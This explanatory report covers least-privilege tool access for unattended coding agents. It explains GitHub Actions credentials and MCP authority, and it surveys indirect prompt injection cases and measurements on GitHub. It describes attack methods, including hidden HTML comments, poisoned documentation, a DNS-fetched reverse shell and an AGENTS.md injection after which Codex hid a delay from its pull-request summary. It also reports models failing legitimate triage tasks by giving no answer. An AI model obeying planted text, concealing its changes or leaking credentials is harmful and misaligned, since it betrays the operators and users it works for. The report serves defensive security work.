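# Least-privilege tool access for autonomous coding agents: prompt injection, MCP authority and credentials in scheduled runs

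## What does an unattended coding agent read, hold and control?

A coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read files, run commands and call tools to do programming work. A developer can approve its actions as they come, but teams also run agents unattended, typically on a temporary machine that starts at a set time, works through a task and shuts down. An unattended agent reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages and bug reports, and often holds credentials that can change a repository, the store of a project's files and their history. A stranger can plant instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from its operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. How much harm follows depends largely on what the run's configuration lets the agent read, write and send. Least privilege is the rule that a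 program should hold only the authority its present task needs. Applying it to an agent means deciding which credentials and tools to withhold, considering each one separately.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a model repeatedly calling tools to complete a task that a user states in ordinary language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, rather than following a path that programmers fixed in code.

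The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles an input from the operator's standing instructions, the task, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes.
2. The model produces text. If the text is an answer, the loop ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its parameters.
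3. The harness checks the call against whatever permissions the operator set and carries it out, for instance by reading a file, fetching a page or running a command.
4. The harness adds the tool's result to the model's input and runs the model again.

Temporal's *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling*, a vendor's programming example, follows this pattern, as do far larger products. The model accesses files and servers only through the harness, which uses credentials that the operator gave to the run. A service receiving a request can identify the caller only by its credential.

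The result of each tool call is added to the same input as the operator's instructions, so a fetched web page becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes this with two graphs. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both. In the review's example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and outsiders can put text in that inbox.

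Some tools come with the harness, and others come from separate programs, called servers, that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling tools. An MCP server usually holds its own credentials, so adding a server can give the agent authority that does not appear in the agent's own settings.

### Running an agent inside GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions is GitHub's system for running automated jobs on the repositories it hosts. A team describes the automation in a workflow, a file stored in the repository. According to GitHub's primer, a workflow consists of jobs, and each job gets a fresh virtual machine, the CI runner. A job's steps run in order and share one file system and one environment, so the agent's step can read anything an earlier step leaves on the disk.

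An event starts the workflow, such as a code push, a new issue, a comment or a scheduled time. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a scheduled workflow can run as often as every five minutes, and it runs on the latest commit of the default branch, which normally holds the project's accepted code.

GitHub restricts the credentials of some workflow runs depending on who triggered them. Anyone can copy a public repository (the copy is called a fork), change the copy and propose the change to the original project as a pull request. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary pull-request trigger, GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets. It applies the same restrictions to pull requests from Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies. A nightly run starts on a schedule, so these restrictions never apply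 to it, even if the agent reads text written by strangers.

Secrets are encrypted values, such as passwords and keys, that a team stores with the repository, the organisation or a deployment environment for jobs to use. GitHub's hardening guide warns that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. The guide also says that a team can attach a secret to an environment and require a reviewer's approval before any job receives it, but this is a poor fit for jobs meant to run overnight with no one present. GitHub's primer says that secrets never appear in logs, but GitHub's *Compromised runners* describes the automatic redaction of logs as a guard against accidents and "not a true security boundary", because a person who controls the commands on the runner can get around it.

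GitHub also automatically creates a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN for every job. According to GitHub's Enterprise Server documentation, the token works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. The workflow file can set the token's access to read, write or none for each area, such as file contents, issues, pull requests, packages and deployments. If the file sets access for any area, every area it omits is set to none, according to GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs*.

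A workflow that doesn't set permissions for its token gets the default of the repository or organisation. When GitHub (2021) introduced this setting, administrators could choose between read and write access in every area, which was the existing default, and read access to the repository's contents. The token's permissions matter even if the workflow never passes the token to an action (a packaged step borrowed from elsewhere), because the action can still access it, as GitHub notes in its tutorial on the subject.

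GITHUB_TOKEN's limitations lead teams to use stronger credentials. Most events triggered with the token start no new workflow, which prevents endless chains of jobs. As a result, a commit that an agent pushes with it will not set off the tests that a human's commit would. The token also cannot be given some permissions, for which GitHub suggests using a token from a GitHub App (an integration that a team installs on chosen repositories) or a personal access token.

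A personal access token is used in place of a user's password and acts with that user's rights. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A classic token reaches every repository in the organisations the user can access, plus all of the user's personal repositories. Its owner can limit the kinds of operation it permits, but not which of those repositories it reaches. A fine-grained token covers the resources of a single user or organisation, and its owner can limit it to named repositories and particular permissions. It can still have an unlimited lifetime unless the organisation forbids it. It also always includes read access to every public repository on GitHub, and giving an agent write permission to something always gives it read permission too.

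GitHub ranks these credentials for use in workflows. GITHUB_TOKEN comes first, followed by deploy keys, which give access to one repository and only for Git operations, and then GitHub App tokens. Personal access tokens rank near the bottom, and GitHub advises never using a classic one. A user's own SSH keys come last. The order reflects how much access each credential gives. A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN gives access to one repository for a few hours, whereas a stolen classic token may give access to the whole organisation until someone revokes it.

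### Least privilege and the confused deputy

That ranking follows the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for multi-user systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, from accidents and errors as much as from attacks. They added that fewer privileged programs means fewer unexpected interactions between them, and fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

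Two of their other principles apply to agents almost as directly. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and adding permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because somebody notices when a missing permission stops a program from working, while a missing restriction breaks nothing and may go unnoticed for years. GitHub's rule that unlisted permissions drop to none is a fail-safe default, and a token that can write everywhere unless somebody restricts it is the opposite. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine the design more closely.

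Least privilege requires knowing in advance what a program needs to do. This is possible for a conventional program because the developer wrote it for a fixed purpose and an auditor can inspect the code. Christodorescu and colleagues show why this is harder for an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. Nobody could have written either policy before the request arrived, and by the second request the agent's input already contains text from the issue, some of it possibly hostile. A nightly job is easier because its task is the same every night, so its owners can work out the permissions before it runs.

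A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an event at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let any user name a file for debugging output. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

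Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could block all writes to that directory, but some users had good reason to put files there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to separate the authority it holds from each.

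An unattended coding agent fits this description closely. The operator's credentials correspond to the compiler's licence, and a sentence on a stranger's web page corresponds to the file name. When the harness pushes a change, GitHub checks that the token permits the push, and it does. The request does not record whether the operator's task or a paragraph in somebody's release notes led the model to make it. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human who set the task.

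An agent is arguably in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's user could enter text in one place, where the compiler expected a file name, and a programmer could in principle find every place where the compiler wrote a file. An agent takes its instructions in plain language, and nearly everything it reads is also in plain language, so there is no single input to check. The harness also cannot simply discard every instruction the agent encounters. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that opens an issue to summarise it, finds that it depends on another issue, and reads both, which the user would probably welcome.

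Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would write debugging output with a capability from the user and statistics with one of its own, so the user could not direct debugging output to the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary permission lists are fundamentally different. But Hardy's remedy relies on a programmer to decide, in code, which authority goes with which action. In an agent that holds all its credentials at once, the model, which the attacker is trying to steer, makes that choice at every call.

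### A nightly job that updates dependencies

In an invented but ordinary case, a small team maintains a public repository that depends on a few dozen third-party packages. A scheduled workflow starts a coding agent at two o'clock every night. The agent reads the packages' release notes on the web and the repository's open issues, decides which packages are worth updating, edits the project's files to match, runs the tests and opens a pull request for someone to review in the morning.

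The team set up the job in an afternoon, granting access until the errors stopped. The job writes to the repository with its GITHUB_TOKEN, which has default permission to read and write in every area. It also has an API key to which model usage is billed and a token for the registry where the team publishes its own packages. Its MCP server can look things up in the organisation's other repositories using an engineer's classic personal access token.

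| Item | What the task needs | What the team granted | What an outsider gains by steering the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes on the web | Pages from a few dozen known projects | Any web address | A place to plant instructions, and a route for sending data out |
| Open issues | Reports that concern dependencies | Every open issue, whoever wrote it | A place to plant instructions that needs only a GitHub account |
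| Files and commands on the runner | Edits to the dependency files; the test suite | Edits to any file; any command | Whatever the disk and the environment hold, credentials included |
| Repository write token (GITHUB_TOKEN) | One new branch and one pull request | Read and write in every area of this repository | Changes to code, issues and releases here until the job ends, where branch rules do not block them |
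| Model API key | Requests to one model, within a nightly budget | A key with no spending limit and no expiry date | Use of the model at the team's expense until somebody revokes the key |
| Package-registry token | Downloads of the team's private packages | Downloads and publishing | A tampered release under the team's name, which users would install as genuine |
| MCP server with an organisation-wide token | A look at which versions two or three sibling repositories use | Read and write in every repository the engineer can reach | Private code from other projects, and the power to alter it |

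Injected instructions can reach the agent through the release notes and issues in the first two rows, but the task requires both, and the agent cannot judge an update without reading the release notes. The team does have room to cut the permissions on the credentials in the other rows. The MCP server's access exceeds what the task needs by the most, because the agent needs only a few version numbers and the token behind the server can rewrite the organisation's code. The registry token may still be more dangerous, because a bad package spreads to people who have never heard of the repository.

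Even the "needs" column includes some access that the agent could do without. A job can produce a pull request without giving the agent any write token if a separate component checks the proposed change and applies it after the agent stops.

### Tool lists, credentials and the machine

The nightly agent's tool list, the permissions on its tokens and the runner's network rules all limit what it can do, but different parties enforce them, so tightening one leaves the others unchanged. The harness enforces the tool list, the service that receives a request enforces what the credential permits, and the runner's operating system and network enforce the rest.

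If the team hides the MCP server's writing tools, the agent sees only functions for searching and reading. This prevents many accidents because the model can no longer call a writing tool, but the token behind the server can still write. If the server runs on the same machine as the agent, and the agent can run commands that read the server's settings, an attacker who steers the agent can make it take the token and write to GitHub directly. A tool list is therefore a firm limit only for an agent that has no general-purpose tool, and a coding agent nearly always has one because it needs to run tests.

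Credential permissions are more reliable because GitHub checks them on its own servers, regardless of which program wrote the request or what the model has read. If the team replaces the classic token with a fine-grained one that can only read three repositories, no text on a web page can give the new token write access. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast such checks with relying on the model's own judgement. If a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% it accepts. However, a read-only credential doesn't limit where data goes after the agent reads it.

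Running each job in a fresh virtual machine prevents damage to one night's disk from carrying over to the next. GitHub's comparison of ordinary Actions jobs with its newer agentic workflows lists network access as unrestricted by default for ordinary jobs and limited to an allowlist of domains for agentic ones. Such an egress allowlist would stop the nightly agent from sending private code to an unlisted server, but not from pasting it into a public comment. The job needs to reach GitHub, and a network rule that allows this generally cannot distinguish a proper comment from an improper one. Whether the comment goes through depends on the token's write permissions.

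Christodorescu and colleagues classify eleven demonstrated attacks on agents by the security principles that failed. They find least-privilege violations in at least four, three of which targeted the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They also find information-flow failures in all four, meaning that the agents had access they didn't need and data could leak out.

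## How does text on a page become an action by the agent?

Suppose one of the packages in the nightly job has a new release, and somebody who can edit its website has added a paragraph to the release notes. The paragraph tells AI agents that the update needs one further step, and the step serves whoever wrote the paragraph. From there the attack uses the ordinary agent loop:

1. The model requests the release notes, as its task requires, and the harness adds the page's text to the input that already holds the operator's instructions.
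2. The model processes the input as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and generates a continuation. If the planted paragraph has enough influence, the continuation is a tool call that carries out the extra step.
3. The team let the job run any command, so the harness runs this one, with the credentials of the run.

Neither the harness's permission check nor GitHub's token check depends on whose words led to the call. Default settings can make such a call more dangerous. GMO Flatt Security points out that Anthropic's GitHub action for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses the Claude GitHub App's token unless a team specifies another, and that this token's permissions are a risk when the workflow processes untrusted text.

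### Why the model can't tell who wrote what

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the first two steps as a formula. An operator's prompt *p* describes the task, the application appends outside data *d*, and the model *F* computes *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ joins two strings end to end. In the paper's example, *p* is an instruction to fix the problems in a bug report, and *d* is the report. Whoever files the report can put instructions in *d*, and *F* receives them in the same string as *p*.

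Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the data separate from the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the same fix isn't possible in language models because they only predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that this flaw can ever be fully repaired, unlike the one in Hardy's compiler.

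Harnesses wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effects. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and wrapped them in the tag for tool output. Across four models, the classifier put the probability that this text came from a user at 76% to 88%, and the probability that it came from a tool at no more than 20%, which shows that the style of the text influenced these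 models' internal activations more than its tag did.

How closely an instruction registers as user text seems to affect whether an agent follows it. Ye and colleagues planted one instruction, to send a secret file to an outsider, in web pages under 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the instruction registered least like user text and 70% when it registered most like it. The framings might have differed in other ways that mattered, but a second experiment changed style more directly. The researchers attached forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time. When they rephrased the forgeries to remove the style and keep the argument, compliance fell to 10%. They measured internal activations only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may keep better track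 of their tags.

Developers often put markers around fetched text and add a warning to treat it as data. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data made injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". The markers and the warning are also tokens in the sequence, so they compete with the planted paragraph for influence over the next token. An attacker can also write a competing label. In the experiment with 212 framings, about a quarter stated outright that the text came from the user, and all of the framings in the top 5% for resemblance to user text were in this group.

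*LTBD* (2026) proposes delimiters that the developer trains instead of writing by hand. Four special markers surround the trusted instruction and the outside data, and training adjusts only the numbers that represent those markers. This may make the boundary clearer to the model, but nothing outside the model enforces it. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is right, a model could still resist most attacks, and finding out how many it resists requires measurement.

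### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered an attacker who leaves text where the application will probably retrieve it, without ever using the application directly. They called this indirect prompt injection, and argued that processing untrusted retrieved text is much like running a stranger's code.

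Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. For code completion, an attacker could put the instructions in code that the victim's project imports. They also described staged attacks, in which a small injection leads the model to fetch a larger one. The models they used are long out of date, but coding agents have since gained tools that make such attacks more damaging.

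### Who can write to what the agent reads

An entry point is any place where an outsider's text can get into the model's input. The nightly job has at least six.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How it reaches the nightly agent |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post on it | The agent fetches release notes or follows a link |
| Issues and pull requests, including titles and comments | Usually anyone with a GitHub account | The agent reads open issues |
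| Hidden HTML comments | Whoever wrote the surrounding text | The agent receives the raw text, and GitHub displays only the visible part |
| Dependency documentation | The package's maintainers, and sometimes anyone who registers with a documentation service | The agent looks up how a new version works |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | People with write access, and any program running in the project's directory | The harness loads the file as guidance for the project |
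| Error messages and tool output | The author of the failing program, and anyone who can send it data | The harness returns the result of a command or an MCP call |

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) classifies text on GitHub by who writes it and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a project's README, its introductory page, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone with an account can put an attack in an issue, which the maintainers' agents read. The nightly agent is exposed to both kinds of attack because it reads its own project's issues and visits the projects its packages come from.

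Hidden text makes either route harder for people to notice. GitHub never displays HTML comments, and a writer can also use invisible Unicode characters or letters in the background colour. Nakibly and Babo describe an issue from July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. On the website it looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys, but its raw text included an HTML comment addressed to the project's own agent for finding duplicate issues. The comment described a fictitious maintenance mode and instructed the agent to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might reveal it. A harness can strip HTML comments before the model receives an issue, but it has to keep the visible text because the agent needs it to do its job.

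An issue's title alone can cause an agent to act. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises the security researcher Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's repository used an AI agent to sort every new issue and let that agent run commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title into the operator's prompt, so the agent received a stranger's words as part of its instructions, without even the weak separation of being labelled as tool output. A title disguised as an error message could lead the agent to install an attacker's software.

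Attackers can reuse web tricks they developed for people against agents. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes a test in which the coding agent OpenHands visited a page that told visitors to follow a set of steps. The agent copied the commands into its terminal.

Documentation can carry an attacker's instructions even when it comes through a service the developer chose and trusts. Context7 supplies coding agents with documentation for software libraries through an MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, an attacker could register a library there with a GitHub account, add custom instructions for AI assistants, and wait for developers to look the library up. Context7 passed on those instructions unchecked. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions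 through 2.1.2 as affected and says that a routine request for documentation could trigger the attack.

Instruction files get more trust than any of these because their purpose is to instruct the agent. One example is AGENTS.md, which typically holds a project's coding conventions. If an attacker alters such a file, the change can also affect later runs. Backslash Security, a security vendor, advises teams to audit instruction files the way they audit build scripts. It also found that the safety checks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, differed between interactive and unattended runs.

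Error reports can come from strangers too. Sentry collects crash reports from running software, and an agent asked to fix a bug may retrieve them through an MCP server. The security company Tenet showed that an attacker could use a public Sentry credential to submit a fake crash report. The agent has no way to verify that an application really crashed, Tenet explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the attacker's code even when they had been instructed to ignore it.

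A malicious MCP server can also plant text in the descriptions of its tools. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on the tool layer to misplaced trust in the source of a message. No second reader checked Chu's categories, but the cases above fit that explanation.

### The Mozilla 0DIN demonstration

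In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). They asked whether someone who controls only a public repository could run code on the machine of a developer who opens it with Claude Code, without putting malicious code in the repository. In their attack, neither the agent nor the repository ever contained the harmful command.

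The demonstration used a project built to look like an ordinary deployment tool. Its setup notes listed two steps, installing the required packages and then running an initialisation command. The developer copied the link and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent read the notes, installed the packages and tried to use the software, which stopped with an error that included the initialisation command, as plenty of legitimate software does. Claude Code ran the command to fix the error.

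The command started a script that appeared to do routine setup. The script looked up a configuration value in an attacker-controlled DNS record (DNS is the internet's directory of domain names) and executed whatever came back. The value opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server that let the attacker run commands with the developer's privileges. The developer's terminal showed two lines, one saying that the platform was initialising and the other that the environment was ready.

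The attacker could now read every key in the developer's environment and install a way back in. The attacker could also change the attack just by editing the DNS record, which left no trace in the repository's history. Hall and Engelbrecht describe how the activity would look ordinary at each safeguard: a code scanner would find a DNS lookup, network monitoring would record a name resolution, and the agent was running a documented setup step. They report one working demonstration and give no success rate.

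A check on the literal command fails here because the project's notes recommended that same command. Its effect depended on a script, which in turn depended on a server that the attacker could change at any moment. Other cases have the same weakness. In a test by NVIDIA, the coding tool Cursor blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through an issue, but then installed a malicious package from a pull request, and the package ran hidden code during installation. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw, which Anthropic fixed in June 2025, that let a hijacked agent leak data through DNS requests using commands that needed no approval.

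Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats this as the main advice for agent designers. Showing this would help a developer who is present to look. But the download server could return harmless content during the check and different content a second later, so the harness would have to run exactly the content it had shown.

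A strict repository scanner could flag the attack, although Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would ever catch it. No scanner could find the command itself, which wasn't in the repository, but the script visibly executed text it had just downloaded, and a scanner could reject any script that does so. This would cause false alarms, since many legitimate installers work the same way.

The nightly job could meet this chain without anyone cloning an unfamiliar repository. A new version of a package could fail during the tests and print a message suggesting a command, and running that command would look like part of the update. NVIDIA lists two controls that don't depend on recognising the malicious text: limits on which network destinations the agent can reach and limits on where it can write files. The network limit would probably have allowed the DNS lookup, but it would have blocked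 the connection to the attacker's server.

### Injection, mistakes and malware

Coding agents also cause harm without any attacker. An agent may write a login page with a security hole because its training data contained many such pages, or delete the wrong file because it misread the task. Filtering the input would not prevent these mistakes, because nobody planted anything in it. The appropriate defences are code review, tests and scanning of the agent's changes, which work much as they do for human programmers.

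Planted text has no effect until a model acts on it, but malware in a dependency can do harm without one. Once the nightly job installs a malicious package and runs its code, that code can use whatever authority the process has, even if the model ignores every planted instruction it reads. Teams defend against such malware by fixing the exact versions they install, scanning packages, and keeping credentials away from the step that runs new code.

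Attackers can combine the two. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, testers added a malicious library to a small program and asked Codex, with its internet access switched off, to change the program's greeting. When the library ran, it detected Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md file containing instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not disclose it. Codex added the delay and a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it, and the pull request summary left it out.

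OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that this adds little risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls the assessment fair, since the library could already run code. The library could presumably have inserted the delay itself. Steering the agent gave the attacker a pull request with a plausible author and a misleading summary, which matters most to a team that reads summaries in the morning instead of the changes.

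The 0DIN attack also falls between the categories. The project's own script did the damage, and it would have compromised the machine of a person who followed the setup notes by hand in the same way. The agent ran the script in response to an error message, and the developer read neither the message nor the script. Limiting the agent's tools could stop it from running the script, while using an isolated machine with no valuable credentials would limit the damage whether the agent or a person ran it.

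## How often are these attacks tried, and how often do they succeed?

Researchers who search large amounts of ordinary text for planted instructions find very few attacks. But when researchers write such instructions themselves, agents often follow them.

### A search of 143 million items on GitHub

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published what they believe is the first large count of text on GitHub that addresses AI agents and is hidden from people. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million mostly older issues, pull requests and comments from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity.

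They first tried searching for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. In one month of GitHub text, this left 123 candidates after some filtering, and 116 of them were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. The researchers therefore looked for concealment instead of wording. On issues, pull requests and comments they extracted HTML comments and found hidden text in 4.9 million items. They narrowed these down in four steps:

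1. A small, fast model (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna) screened every item and flagged 34,448 that might address an agent.
2. A stronger model (gpt-5.6-terra) checked those and kept 13,141.
3. The researchers removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from the project's own template, a form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request.
4. People read the remaining 5,251 items one by one, with the visible text and the repository in view, and accepted 2,281.

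The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of those last 5,251 items as attacks, and human reviewers confirmed 32 of them. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category. Nobody reviewed the items that the models had discarded, so the count excludes any attacks that both models failed to recognise.

The 2,281 hidden texts have four uses.

| Use | Texts | Example |
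|---|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | An agent posts a hidden claim on an issue so that the project's other agents skip it |
| Someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| A project restricts other people's agents | 345 | A template tells contributors' agents to leave one section for a human |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | A fake internal note tells a project's agent that an issue has already passed review |

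The researchers counted a text as an attack if it was written to make somebody's agent act against that person or project. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes that were openly identified as tests. Six of the 43 attacks send data to services that security researchers favour for such probes. The reviewers kept these because a real attacker can use the same services, so some of the 43 may be security research.

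The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Four of the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks) had an attack in their README. These four attacks used only two different texts, each found in two copies of a project. Another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories contained no attacks.

Hidden text for agents is becoming more common because projects are using it to communicate with their own agents. That use grew fivefold per million new items between June and September. Attacks went from 15 in June to 5, 8 and 4 in the following months, too few to show a trend. Attackers could still exploit the projects' own use of hidden text later. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers, in ten projects, that record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote it could accept a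 forgery. They found no attack that had copied a real marker.

### What the attackers wanted

Attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 are addressed to a particular agent that the project runs, and 17 of those are addressed to a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues. Nineteen are in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine contain the names of the agent's actual tools or output fields, so their writers had read the project's workflow file.

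The most common aim, in 19 attacks, is to steal secrets. In most of these, the attacker asks the agent to reveal its run's credentials, as in the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI repository. In another 16, the attacker tries to use the agent for an unrelated task. Eleven of those come from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to star all of the account's projects. In a less obvious case, the owner of a small chat game lets a coding agent implement users' requests. One user requested a new command and hid a clause in the request that would award that user a million points. The user also asked the agent to keep this secret during review.

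The last eight attacks try to forge the agent's verdict, for instance by making a triage agent report that an issue passed its checks. A forged verdict could affect more than that issue, because a project may use the verdict to decide what its other automation is allowed to process.

Projects rarely remove these texts. When the researchers checked again on November 10, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact, and only one targeted project had deleted its item. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that reads old issues can still encounter an attack posted months earlier.

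### Would these attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five models, away from any live system. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and could request four tools, including one for running commands. The tools were fake and only recorded requests. Each model received every item twice, once in full and once without its HTML comments. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model took the planted action when the comments were present and did not take it when they were removed.

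Four of the five models never complied: Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5, claude-sonnet-5-5 and claude-opus-5-5, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. These were 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight failures happened when the model was acting as a triage agent. Teams have good reason to pick a small, cheap model for that job because the agent runs on every new issue.

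The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Even if future attacks resembled these 43, zero failures in 43 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Each model also responded only once per attack, so attacks that needed several turns could not succeed. The selection of attacks may have helped gpt-5.6-terra in particular, because that model chose which texts to keep for human review.

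The Claude models also avoided some attacks by giving no answer, which meant the legitimate task failed too. Opus gave no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16. Without the hidden text, Opus still gave no answer for six items and Sonnet for four. Terra did best, answering every time and obeying no attack.

In the search, where luna's only job was to look for planted instructions, it flagged all 43 of these texts. When it had an issue to triage, it followed the instructions in eight of them. A separate screening step may therefore catch attacks that the same model would follow while working, although luna's screening also flagged thousands of harmless texts.

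Removing HTML comments reduced luna's successes to zero. It also removes the notes that projects hide for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it. An attacker can respond by putting the instruction in visible text.

### One agent's exposure over a year

Suppose an agent reads 200 GitHub items a day. Over a year it reads 73,000. If attacks were spread evenly, at one in 3.3 million items, its chance of meeting at least one would be

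1 − (1 − 1/3,300,000)^73,000 ≈ 0.022,

or about 2%. If the agent ran on luna and failed at the rate in the replay, its chance of obeying one during the year would be around 0.4%. A thousand such agents would together meet about 22 attacks a year.

Attacks are spread unevenly, so the 2% average is accurate for few projects. Four of the 43 attacks were in the Gemini CLI repository, and an agent that read every new issue there would have met all four between March and August 2026. An ordinary project's risk from this source is below average. If we leave out the six large vendors and the account that filed eleven identical issues, 13 attacks remain, or one in about 11 million items, and the yearly chance falls to roughly 0.7%. An ordinary project can also become a more likely target without changing its agent, for example by becoming popular or by publishing a workflow that somebody finds easy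 to exploit.

The estimate also covers only part of what an agent reads. The search excluded instructions in plain view, so it would have missed an attack in an issue's title like the one on Cline. It also didn't cover source code or instruction files. The nightly job reads release notes on the web too. An earlier study that Nakibly and Babo cite found about 13 planted instructions per million web pages, many of them harmless. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google saw malicious instructions on the web increase by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

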